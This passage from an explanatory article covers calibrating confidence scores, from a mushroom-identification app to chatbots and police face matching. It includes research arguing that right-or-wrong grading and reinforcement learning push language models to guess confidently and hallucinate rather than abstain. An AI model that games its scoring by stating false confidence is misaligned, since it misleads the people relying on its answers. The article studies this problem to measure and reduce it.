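If the 90th result is 0.80, the app lists every species that scores at least 20%. With scores of 63%, 23% and 14%, the forager would see "chanterelle or false chanterelle".

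In the proof, the new photo is the hundredth. If it comes from the same source as the other 99, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted order, so the chance that it falls in the first 90 is 90%. Ties can only raise this chance. The proof doesn't require the scores to be calibrated, or even good, though bad scores make the lists longer.

What the method guarantees is

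$$P(\text{true species is on the list}) \geq 0.90$$

where the probability is an average over random draws of both the 99 calibration photos and the new one. It isn't a 90% chance for the photo on the screen. Nor does it hold for each species, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) showed with tissue slides. If one photo in a hundred is of a splendid webcap, the app could leave the webcap off the list every time it was the right answer and still achieve 90% overall. In the example above, the webcap had a 14% score and didn't make the list.

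A developer can run the procedure separately for the webcap, using only webcap photos. But limiting missed webcaps to 1% requires at least 99 photos, because with fewer, the position in step 2 is past the end of the sorted results.

Coverage also depends on which photos happen to be in the calibration set. With 99 photos, one developer's lists may contain the right species 84% of the time and another's 95%, although the average over all such developers is 90%. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) cautions that coverage in a real deployment can fall below the stated rate for this reason. Using more calibration photos narrows the spread.

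### When the base rate changes

All these corrections tie a score to the mix of cases in the data used to fit it. Suppose a developer calibrates a webcap detector on a collection in which half the photos show webcaps, and that photos scored 0.9 there are webcaps 90% of the time. Foragers then use it where one photo in 100 shows a webcap. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a photo with score s shows one:

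$$P(W \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid W)\,P(W)}{P(s \mid W)\,P(W) + P(s \mid \text{not } W)\,P(\text{not } W)}$$

Dividing this by the matching expression for "not W" turns it into odds:

$$\frac{P(W \mid s)}{P(\text{not } W \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid W)}{P(s \mid \text{not } W)} \times \frac{P(W)}{P(\text{not } W)}$$

In the balanced collection, the left side is 0.9/0.1 = 9 and the last fraction is 1. So the middle fraction is 9, which means a webcap is nine times as likely as another mushroom to get this score. In the woods, the last fraction is 0.01/0.99, so the odds become 9/99, or 1 to 11, and the probability is 1/12, about 8%.

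Counting gives the same answer. Suppose 9% of webcaps and 1% of other mushrooms score about 0.9. Among 10,000 photos from the woods, 100 show webcaps and 9,900 show other mushrooms, so 9 webcaps and 99 other mushrooms get that score. Webcaps are therefore 9 of the 108 mushrooms that score about 0.9, or 8.3%.

For any calibrated score p, old base rate π and new base rate π′, the corrected probability is

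$$p' = \frac{p\,\pi'/\pi}{p\,\pi'/\pi + (1-p)(1-\pi')/(1-\pi)}$$

This is the two-class version of the correction that Picek and colleagues apply to many species. The developer needs only the new base rate, not new photos, but errors in that rate change the corrected probability almost in proportion. If webcaps were really two in 100, the probability would be 16%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* suggests that hospitals take the rate from past years' patient records and reweight or resample the calibration cases to match. An app developer might use a fungal atlas, though foragers don't photograph mushrooms at random.

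The calculation assumes that each kind of mushroom, webcaps included, looks the same in the new place as in the old one. Patrone and Kearsley (2025) explain in *Probabilistic Consistency in Machine Learning and Its Connection to Uncertainty Quantification* that this is often reasonable, because a class can be more common in one population than in another without its members looking any different. But if the webcaps in the new place are older and drier than those in the collection, the factor of 9 is wrong, and Bayes' rule can't supply the right one.

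### When the inputs change

Distribution shift is any difference between the test data and the data in use, whether in base rates, cameras, weather or places. If the inputs change, the developer can weight the old calibration cases so that their mix resembles the new one. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states that the right label for a given input must stay the same and that the old data must include every kind of input in the new setting. Weighting cannot, for example, make up for a calibration set with no photos taken in fog.

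#### The 2019 experiments

Ovadia and colleagues, at Google, ran the first large comparison of what happens to corrected scores when inputs change. They fitted temperatures on clean photos, then distorted the test photos in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths. One of their collections, CIFAR-10, contains tiny pictures in ten categories. The table gives the ECE across the 80 distorted versions of each test set.

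| | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Ten networks averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, worst quarter above | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, worst quarter above | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling still helped on these photos, but it left large errors under strong distortion, where averaging did much better. For a model that predicted clicks on advertisements, temperature scaling gave a slightly worse Brier score than no correction. Good calibration on the original test data was usually a poor predictor of calibration after the data changed.

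#### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Artificial blur only roughly approximates how data change in a new hospital or forest, so Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with changes taken from real data, including different scanners, patient populations and locations. Averaging again improved calibration, and so did starting from a network already trained on a very large image collection. Two newer techniques designed for changed data had no consistent advantage over simpler ones.

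For single models, the most effective method was to add photos of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the calibration set, about one for every ten examples already there. This probably works by making the correction more cautious in general. It improved calibration on changed data but often worsened it on familiar data, and it didn't help ensembles.

A correction can also make calibration worse. EVA is one of the underconfident newer models that Hekler and colleagues tested. Temperature scaling raised its scores to match its accuracy on ordinary photos. Heavy distortion reduced that accuracy, so the lower, uncorrected scores became the closer match. At the two highest levels of distortion, EVA's ECE was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it.

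The worst results so far are for satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 networks on four image collections with simulated cloud, motion blur and sensor noise. Under moderate cloud, the networks trained on satellite or aerial images had an average ECE of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it. Developers of such models rarely check calibration, and none of the 152 papers on them that the researchers examined reported a measure of it.

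Averaging helped only partly here, and it made one network's calibration worse under the thickest cloud. The ensembles differed from those behind the 2019 and 2025 results, which seem to conflict with this one. Lehmann and colleagues varied only a small final layer of one fixed network, so the members shared most of their weaknesses. Another method, which replaced that layer with a Gaussian process (a statistical model), roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

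Withholding low-confidence answers didn't reliably help the satellite models either. On clear images, discarding the least confident tenth of answers raised accuracy on the rest. As the distortion grew, that gain shrank to nothing, because many of the wrong answers had high scores. The clouds were simulated and the researchers didn't retrain the underlying networks, so the figures may not carry over to a working system. But developers can't rely on low scores to detect a change in conditions.

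#### Prediction sets under the same changes

The guarantee for prediction sets holds only if new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) built sets to contain the right answer 80% of the time on CIFAR-10 pictures. On two newer collections of similar pictures, the sets contained it 66% and 64% of the time. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled pictures from each new collection raised the rates to 80% and 79%, but made the sets larger.

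Larger failures have occurred outside image classification. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined prediction tasks on tabular data from the COVID-19 period. Coverage was mostly near the 90% target on the validation data, but later ranged from 12% on one task to 100% on another. Standard statistical tests detected a change in the data for every task, so a developer couldn't use them to tell which predictions had become useless.

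### Objects the model has never seen

When the camera or weather changes, the right answer is still on the app's list. But a forager may also photograph a species that isn't on the list, or a piece of orange peel, and softmax will still divide all the probability among the listed species, with none left for "none of these".

One listed species can still get a high percentage, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from each of the earlier logits of 4, 2 and 1 gives −6, −8 and −9. These lower values may mean that the photo is a poor match for all three species, yet chanterelle still gets 84%. A photo of orange peel can get this score if it resembles a chanterelle sufficiently more than it resembles the other two species. Training does not prevent this, because every training photo showed a listed species and the training penalty fell whenever that species'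 share rose. The network was never trained on a photo for which an even spread of scores was the right response.

Ovadia and colleagues showed pictures without digits to models trained on handwritten digits, and most of the methods they tested still produced high confidence scores. They also tested classifiers for ten kinds of bacteria on a mixture of DNA sequences from those ten and from 60 others. Even the best method was right less than 65% of the time on answers with at least 90% confidence.

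Prediction sets don't solve the problem, since a list drawn from known species can't include an unknown one. Developers can add a "none of these" class and train it on other objects, which helps to the extent that those objects resemble what users will photograph. They can also use the overall level of the logits, which softmax throws away. One technique that Roschewitz and colleagues tested uses this level to set a separate temperature for each photo, but plain temperature scaling did as well when given the same unrelated texture photos to learn from.

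Another approach uses the long list of numbers that a network computes, before the logits, to describe each photo's features. A separate detector can measure how far this list is from those of the training photos and reject the photo if it is too far from all of them. Lehmann and colleagues consider such detectors more promising than anything based on the model's own confidence, though nobody has yet shown that they lead to better-calibrated percentages. Even without that improvement, a mushroom app would benefit from rejecting the orange peel.

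### Maintaining a published score

A calibrated percentage can go out of date, so a developer who shows one to users has to keep it accurate. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022), in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, advise turning requirements into numerical acceptance criteria before choosing a method. For example, the mushroom app's developer might promise that answers shown as 90% are right at least 85% of the time in each region where the app is sold.

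#### What to log

For every answer, the developer should keep the logits, the percentage shown, the versions of the network and the correction, the date, the type of phone and a rough location. With the logits on file, the developer can refit a temperature or recalculate for a new base rate without running the network again.

The log also needs correct identifications, which are the expensive part. A mycologist should identify a random sample of the mushrooms, and a separate sample of dangerous species, from specimens as well as photos. Relying on specimens that users choose to send in would bias the result, because people are more likely to send a mushroom that worries them. Checking about 400 answers at one confidence level gives the accuracy at that level to within three or four percentage points.

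#### When to retest

Any change to the network, the image processing or the species list requires a new test before release, as does a launch in a new region or a new phone camera that many users have. Because seasons matter for mushrooms, the app also needs scheduled tests at different times of year. The results should be broken down by condition, since *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) found patterns in separate conditions that did not appear in the overall figures.

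Between tests, the developer can watch for changes that can be detected without labels, such as a jump in the share of photos identified as webcaps or in the share that a detector rejects. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) include similar monitors for a system's environment, health and behaviour in templates for safety arguments written for a British defence laboratory. An alarm is a reason to check some specimens, but it doesn't show whether the percentages are still right, as the COVID-19 tasks demonstrate. The lack of an alarm doesn't show this either, since the satellite models stayed confident as their accuracy collapsed.

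#### When to withdraw the number

If the base rate is the only thing that has changed, and the developer knows the new one, Bayes' rule is enough to correct the score. If the inputs have changed and new labelled cases are available, the developer can refit the correction and test it again. In other situations, the developer should stop displaying the percentage until there is evidence that it is accurate.

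Suppose a check of 400 answers displayed with 90% confidence finds 332 correct, or 83%, with a 95% range of about 79% to 87%. Chance can't explain the shortfall from 90%, and the app is probably below its promised 85%, so the developer should stop showing the figure while refitting. The app shouldn't show a percentage for a region with no checked specimens, even if it did well in Denmark.

If the app removes the percentage but still shows the name, foragers may trust the name just as much. When confusing two species could be fatal, as with the chanterelle and the splendid webcap, the app should also withhold the name and show "not identified".

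## Getting a usable confidence from a language model

The forager could also describe the yellow mushroom to a chatbot and get a paragraph in reply. A chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every token, but none of these is the probability that the reply is true. A developer can estimate that probability from the token probabilities, by asking the model to state a percentage, or by asking the same question several times and seeing how often the answers agree.

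### Why a fluent answer has no natural score

At each step the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities, as in the mushroom app. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For a question x and an answer of T tokens, w₁ to w_T, the probability of the whole answer is

$$P(\text{answer}) = P(w_1 \mid x)\times P(w_2 \mid x, w_1)\times \dots \times P(w_T \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{T-1})$$

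Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens, each of which depends on the question and the tokens before it, gives the probability of the whole answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, call this the natural extension of a classifier's confidence. But it measures how likely the model is to produce those exact words, and the same fact can usually be worded in many ways.

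Suppose the model would reply "chanterelle" with probability 50%, "golden chanterelle" with 20%, "Cantharellus cibarius" with 15% and "false chanterelle" with 15%. If the first three name the same species, the model gives that species 85%, although no single reply gets more than 50%.

Longer replies also get lower products, whether or not they are less reliable. Suppose a reply has 20 tokens, of which 19 are routine wording at 99% each and one is the species name at 50%. The product is 41%. To adjust for length, researchers often take the T-th root, where T is the number of tokens, which here gives 96%. That is misleadingly high for the forager, who cares only about the species name.

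Even the probability of the species name on its own depends on what people have written about mushrooms. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that language models reproduce errors from their training data. A false claim repeated on many websites becomes a likely continuation.

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of the difficulty of getting a usable confidence from a language model. When the only possible replies are A, B, C and D, the probability the model assigns to its chosen letter works like a classifier's score, and a tester can check it in the same way.

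### Using the token probabilities

Token probabilities require almost no extra computation, since the model already produces them, but the developer needs access to them. They are also less informative when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence of a model trained to reason this way. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.36 on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. The reasoning had usually already determined the answer, so the answer's tokens had probabilities close to 1 whether or not the answer was right.

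The same scores separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72, the highest of any method in that experiment. A correction such as Platt scaling could probably have made them much better calibrated. On mathematics problems the AUROC was 0.52, barely above guessing, and rescaling the scores would not improve it.

### Asking the model for a percentage

A developer can add "state how confident you are, from 0 to 100" to any question and get a number using only a few extra tokens. Researchers call this verbalized confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that, in models trained to follow instructions, it is sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities.

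The number is generated text, though, and it changes with the wording of the request. Instruction-trained models are also significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer supplied by the user. A model can even be highly confident in two incompatible answers. Damani and colleagues collected different answers to questions that had only one right answer and added up the stated confidences. The total should be at most 100%, but it was often higher on unfamiliar kinds of question.

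### Asking several times

Language models usually choose tokens with some randomness, so repeating a question can produce different answers, and the share of replies that agree can serve as a confidence score. If seven out of ten replies identify a mushroom as a chanterelle, the confidence in that answer is 70%. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates, which a check for agreement would have flagged as unreliable.

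Repetition would have worked less well on another of the paper's examples. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered "2" or "3" in all ten trials. The right answer is 1, so at least half of the trials gave the same wrong number. Repetition can detect errors that vary between attempts, but it can't distinguish a consistent misconception from knowledge.

This method also requires the most computation. *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova, 2024) points out that computation grows in proportion to the number of runs, so ten answers take about ten times as much as one. Another language model, or less often a person, must then decide which answers mean the same thing. This is simple for dates but hard for a page of advice, which may contain twenty claims, only some of which appear in every version.

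### What post-training did to GPT-4

Developers build a language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's calibration before and after reinforcement learning, using the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues reprint the report's charts.

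Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining should produce calibrated probabilities. Pretraining minimises log loss, a proper scoring rule. If scaling all of the model's high probabilities up or down by a common factor would lower the loss, training hasn't yet reached a minimum and will tend to make that change. Reinforcement learning maximises a reward instead, so nothing keeps the probabilities calibrated.

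The GPT-4 result is old, and it concerned the probabilities one model assigned to answer letters, not the percentages a chatbot states. But developers have published little to replace it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For every family, these documents reported results on dozens of tests but no measure of calibration. The researchers describe their review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. Calibration figures for recent models therefore come mostly from outside researchers.

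### How recent models score

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested the confidence percentages stated by 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were practically unanswerable, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103, and GPT-5 scored 0.117 at its standard setting. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random-guessing baseline. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test, which scored 0.367. Nearly all its percentages were either close to 25% or above 80%.

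A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as the best models. The similarity is a little misleading because Brier scores also depend on accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of questions correctly and the volunteer 70.5%. If the stated confidence had always equaled overall accuracy, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. The volunteer's confidence ratings therefore separated right answers from wrong ones much better than Gemini's, though one person is weak evidence about people in general.

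Calibration errors are much larger on harder questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* consists of 2,500 expert-written questions, and its leaderboard reports a calibration error that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more. When the exam first appeared, models typically got less than 10% right, with calibration errors above 80 points. A February 2026 copy of the results in the wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 45.9% accuracy with an error of 50, Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.4% with 46, and GPT-5 Pro at 31.6% with 49. After a September 2026 update, the most accurate model on the leaderboard scored 54.8% with an error of 39, and the second most accurate scored 46.5% with an error of 20.

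That is real progress, but 20 points is still a lot. The exam does exaggerate the problem, though, because its organisers accepted only questions that leading models of the time failed. Even a well-calibrated model will look overconfident on questions chosen this way. Wrong entries in the answer key have the same effect, and the organisers have had to remove some. An error of 39 points on this exam therefore doesn't mean that the model's percentages are 39 points off on everyday questions.

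On logical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. At particular confidence levels, however, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.5 for GPT-5.2 and 0.75 for Gemini 3.1. At the highest level, the gap was only 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. The ECE doesn't show that difference, which would matter to a developer who planned to act only on the most confident answers.

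### The argument that grading rewards guessing

In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech offered an explanation for why models give confident false answers, which researchers call hallucinations. Their explanation starts with pretraining. Some facts, such as a little-known person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified assumptions, a pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least about the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

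The proof assumes a pretrained model that is calibrated, and the published version concludes that a model which never hallucinates should be poorly calibrated. "Calibrated" here means that the model produces kinds of text about as often as they occur in the training data, which is different from attaching accurate confidence to its answers. A model that replies "I don't know" whenever it is asked for an obscure person's birthday is poorly calibrated in this sense, but the confidence it attaches to the answers it does give can still be accurate.

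The second part is about why post-training doesn't remove the errors. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and abstaining earns 0, so a model always gets a higher average score by guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined were graded this way. Developers choose training methods and models by their test scores, so they favour models that guess.

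#### Confidence targets

Their remedy is to put a confidence target, t, in the question itself. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If an answer has probability q of being right, its expected score is

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when q is greater than t. At a target of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain. One that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 and should answer. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty at 75% as 2. With that penalty, the model that is 70% sure would expect +0.1 and should guess.)

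The scheme also lets testers check calibration without asking the model for a number. They run the same questions at targets of, say, 50%, 75% and 90%, and see whether the model answers fewer questions and makes fewer errors as the target rises. This works better for long replies than token probabilities do, because it doesn't depend on how the model words them.

#### Objections

Penalizing errors doesn't give a model an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to answers that are right only 60% of the time. With a 75% confidence target, where a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, the model will answer and average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points per question. The low score reveals the overconfidence, but someone still has to correct it.

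Any target is also somewhat arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which differs between users. They also accept that grading answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" ignores how bad an error is. Such grading would penalize a wrong date for a mushroom's discovery as heavily as a wrong statement that it is edible. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense would keep existing scores and publish a calibration figure beside each one, though they consider the two reforms compatible.

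The arithmetic proves that guessing raises test scores, but it is harder to judge how much of the guessing by today's chatbots comes from developers trying to raise those scores.

#### Later tests

The published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026), includes some evidence. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy. When the questions stated how answers would be scored, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two.

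They also tried a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced correct answers, so a developer ranked on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. Scoring that openly rewarded abstention favoured adopting it. This confirms that the scoring rule affects the incentive to use the safeguard, although the change in ranking follows largely from the rule itself.

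The commercial tester Artificial Analysis already penalises errors. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalise abstaining, which amounts to a 50% target. For the first version, released in November 2025, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a right one. On the harder October 2026 version, Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54. Of the questions it didn't get right, it answered 11% wrongly and abstained or answered partially on the rest. Together, these figures imply that it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its lower net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong.

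### Training a model to state its chances

Damani and colleagues, at MIT, changed the reward itself. In ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. In their method, the model also states a confidence q and receives

$$R = o - (q - o)^2$$

where o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the answer's contribution to the Brier score. A right answer at 90% earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% earns −0.01.

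If an answer has a true chance p of being right and the model states exactly p, the expected reward is p². This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. Rewarding the Brier score alone would not work, because a model could get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers at 0% confidence. Replacing the squared term with log loss would also fail. A model that correctly states a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is worse than the 0 it would get for stating 0% confidence in an answer that is certainly wrong.

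Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some with the relevant paragraphs removed. It was tested on more HotpotQA questions and on six datasets it had not trained on.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other collections | ECE on other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
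| Right-or-wrong reward, with a second model to score confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with calibration term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the calibration term lowered accuracy by about one point and almost eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE). Training on mathematics gave a similar pattern, with an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the ordinary reward. Asking the model trained with the ordinary reward to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

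On unfamiliar questions, a right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse, while a reward that penalised overconfidence improved it in the same model with the same data. This is more direct evidence on the argument about incentives than a survey of tests can give, though the model was far smaller than those behind popular chatbots. An ECE of 0.21 is also too high for a percentage that users will take literally.

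### What users and buyers can get today

Someone using a chatbot normally sees only its text. Software developers who pay for a model through a programming interface may also see token probabilities, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that commercial providers often restrict access to them. The researchers therefore relied on stated percentages for every OpenAI, Anthropic and Google model in their test. Anyone who runs an open model such as Llama, Qwen or Gemma on their own computers can read all of its token probabilities.

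A buyer can still get a confidence from any of these companies' models by asking for a percentage or, at greater cost, by repeating the question and measuring how often the answers agree. The buyer should treat either number as a raw score, whatever the provider claims for it. The buyer can measure the score's calibration and fit a Platt correction using a few hundred questions from the intended use that have reliable answers. The correction applies only to the model version and exact request wording that the buyer tested.

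## Setting the alarm threshold in face matching and weapon detection

Face-search software and weapon detectors scan large numbers of people who never asked to be checked, and report only those whose score passes a threshold. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many innocent people the police will look at and how many wanted or armed people the system will miss.

### From a photo to a similarity score

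AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes the steps in its documentation for Rekognition, a face-matching service that customers build into their own products. The software finds the face in a photo, crops and straightens it, and converts it into a list of numbers called a face vector. Training pushes these lists close together for photos of the same person and further apart for photos of different people. A common way to compare two lists, u and v, is the cosine of the angle between them:

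$$\text{similarity}(u, v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. Developers can rescale it to any range, and Rekognition's scores run from 0 to 100. A phone that checks its owner's face makes one such comparison. A police search compares a photo of an unknown person, the probe, with every photo in a gallery and lists the closest matches.

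The formula doesn't account for how many other people have similar faces, so a similarity of 0.95 isn't a 95% chance that two photos show the same person. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software that UK police use. When the person in the probe photo wasn't in the gallery, no search returned a match at a threshold of 0.90, but nearly a third did at 0.70. The laboratory warns that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable, so these figures apply only to that software.

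Amazon's public explanation is confusing on this point. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* defines the similarity score as how likely two faces are to belong to the same person, then cautions that even a 99% score doesn't guarantee a match.

### Why a large gallery produces strangers

Suppose face-matching software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. A search through a gallery of 10 million faces then gives the police about 10 wrong names on average, plus the right one if the wanted person is in the gallery.

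Over many searches, the share of returned names that are right is about

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + N f}$$

where π is the chance that the wanted person is in the gallery, t the chance that the software finds a person who is there, N the number of faces and f the false match rate per comparison. Take π as 50% and t as 99%. With 10,000 faces in the gallery, 98% of the names are right. With 10 million, fewer than 5% are, although the software and the threshold are the same.

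The one-in-a-million rate is realistic. AWS reports that an outside laboratory tested Rekognition at a threshold of 95 on sharp, well-lit photos of six demographic groups. In the group with the most false matches, 99.99988% of pairs of different people scored below the threshold, which leaves 1.2 false matches per million. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), UK police can search about 19 million photos of people in custody. At that rate, each search of a gallery that size would return about 23 photos of strangers.

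### When almost nobody is armed

A weapon detector has a similar problem, because almost everyone it scans is unarmed. Suppose that 10 people in a million carry a gun, and that the detector finds 99% of the guns and wrongly flags 0.1% of the unarmed people.

| | People | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Armed | 10 | 9.9 |
| Unarmed | 999,990 | about 1,000 |

Only about 1% of the alarms are real (9.9 of about 1,010). Perfect detection would add just 0.1 real alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to one in 100,000. A vendor could truthfully advertise this detector as 99.9% accurate, but a device that never raised an alarm would be 99.999% accurate.

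Whether 1% is good enough depends on what an alarm sets off. If p is a calibrated probability that the person has a gun, an alarm is worth raising when the expected harm of staying silent exceeds that of a false alarm. That is the case when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

where C_F is the harm of a false alarm and C_M the harm of a missed gun. If a missed gun is 10,000 times as bad as making a member of staff look at a picture for a few seconds, staff should see anything above about 0.01%. If it is 100 times as bad as sending armed officers to confront a teenager, the police should hear only about cases above roughly 1%. Those ratios are invented, and people will disagree about the real ones, but a school plainly needs a higher bar for calling the police than for asking someone to look.

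A raw score can't be used in the formula because it isn't a probability. AWS advises customers to collect representative pairs of faces, label them as matches or non-matches, and try different thresholds until the errors are acceptable. The same method works for weapon detection, but a school has few images of real guns from its own cameras.

### Rekognition and the members of Congress

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition to compare every member of the US Congress with 25,000 public arrest photos. The test, which cost $12.33, falsely matched 28 members with people in the photos (Snow, 2018, *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*).

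The software made about 13.4 million comparisons (535 members times 25,000 photos), so 28 false matches is roughly two per million. Even at that rate, it matched one member in 19 with somebody else's arrest photo.

Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. Those falsely matched included six members of the Congressional Black Caucus, among them the civil rights leader John Lewis. If every member of Congress had been equally likely to be falsely matched, a gap that large would arise by chance in about one test in 70. But the software may not be the only cause, because a gallery with many Black faces is more likely to contain a lookalike for a Black politician.

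#### 80% or 99%

The ACLU had used Rekognition's default threshold of 80%, which Amazon said was the wrong setting. A spokesperson said that 80% was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals", but that Amazon guided police to use at least 95%. Amazon raised the figure to 99% in a blog post the same day, according to *About-Face*, a timeline by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight. In the post, Amazon acknowledged the 80% default but called it wrong for public safety, as confirmed by extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018).

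The ACLU replied that Amazon's own website illustrated "Face-Based User Verification" with an 80% score. According to POGO, an earlier Amazon post, published with a police client, used 85% in an example about finding persons of interest.

Gizmodo's *Defense of Amazon's Face Recognition Tool Undermined* then reported that the only police force Amazon had acknowledged as a client, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, used no threshold. "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold," the office said. Its system showed investigators the five closest faces, however low their scores. The office told Gizmodo that it treated these as leads and that its policy forbade enforcement action based on a lead alone. Amazon defended the practice, and later went back to recommending a 99% threshold.

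One of the sheriff's slides presents a correct identification with a score of 96.03%, which the recommended 99% threshold would have hidden.

The ACLU tested Rekognition at its default settings, so its result shows what a customer gets by leaving them alone, not how the software performs at the 99% threshold Amazon advises. I find the default performance more useful to know for a product on open sale, particularly since Amazon told Gizmodo that police who ignored the 99% advice were not using Rekognition irresponsibly. AWS has since imposed a moratorium on police use of its face comparison in criminal investigations.

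### The UK police threshold

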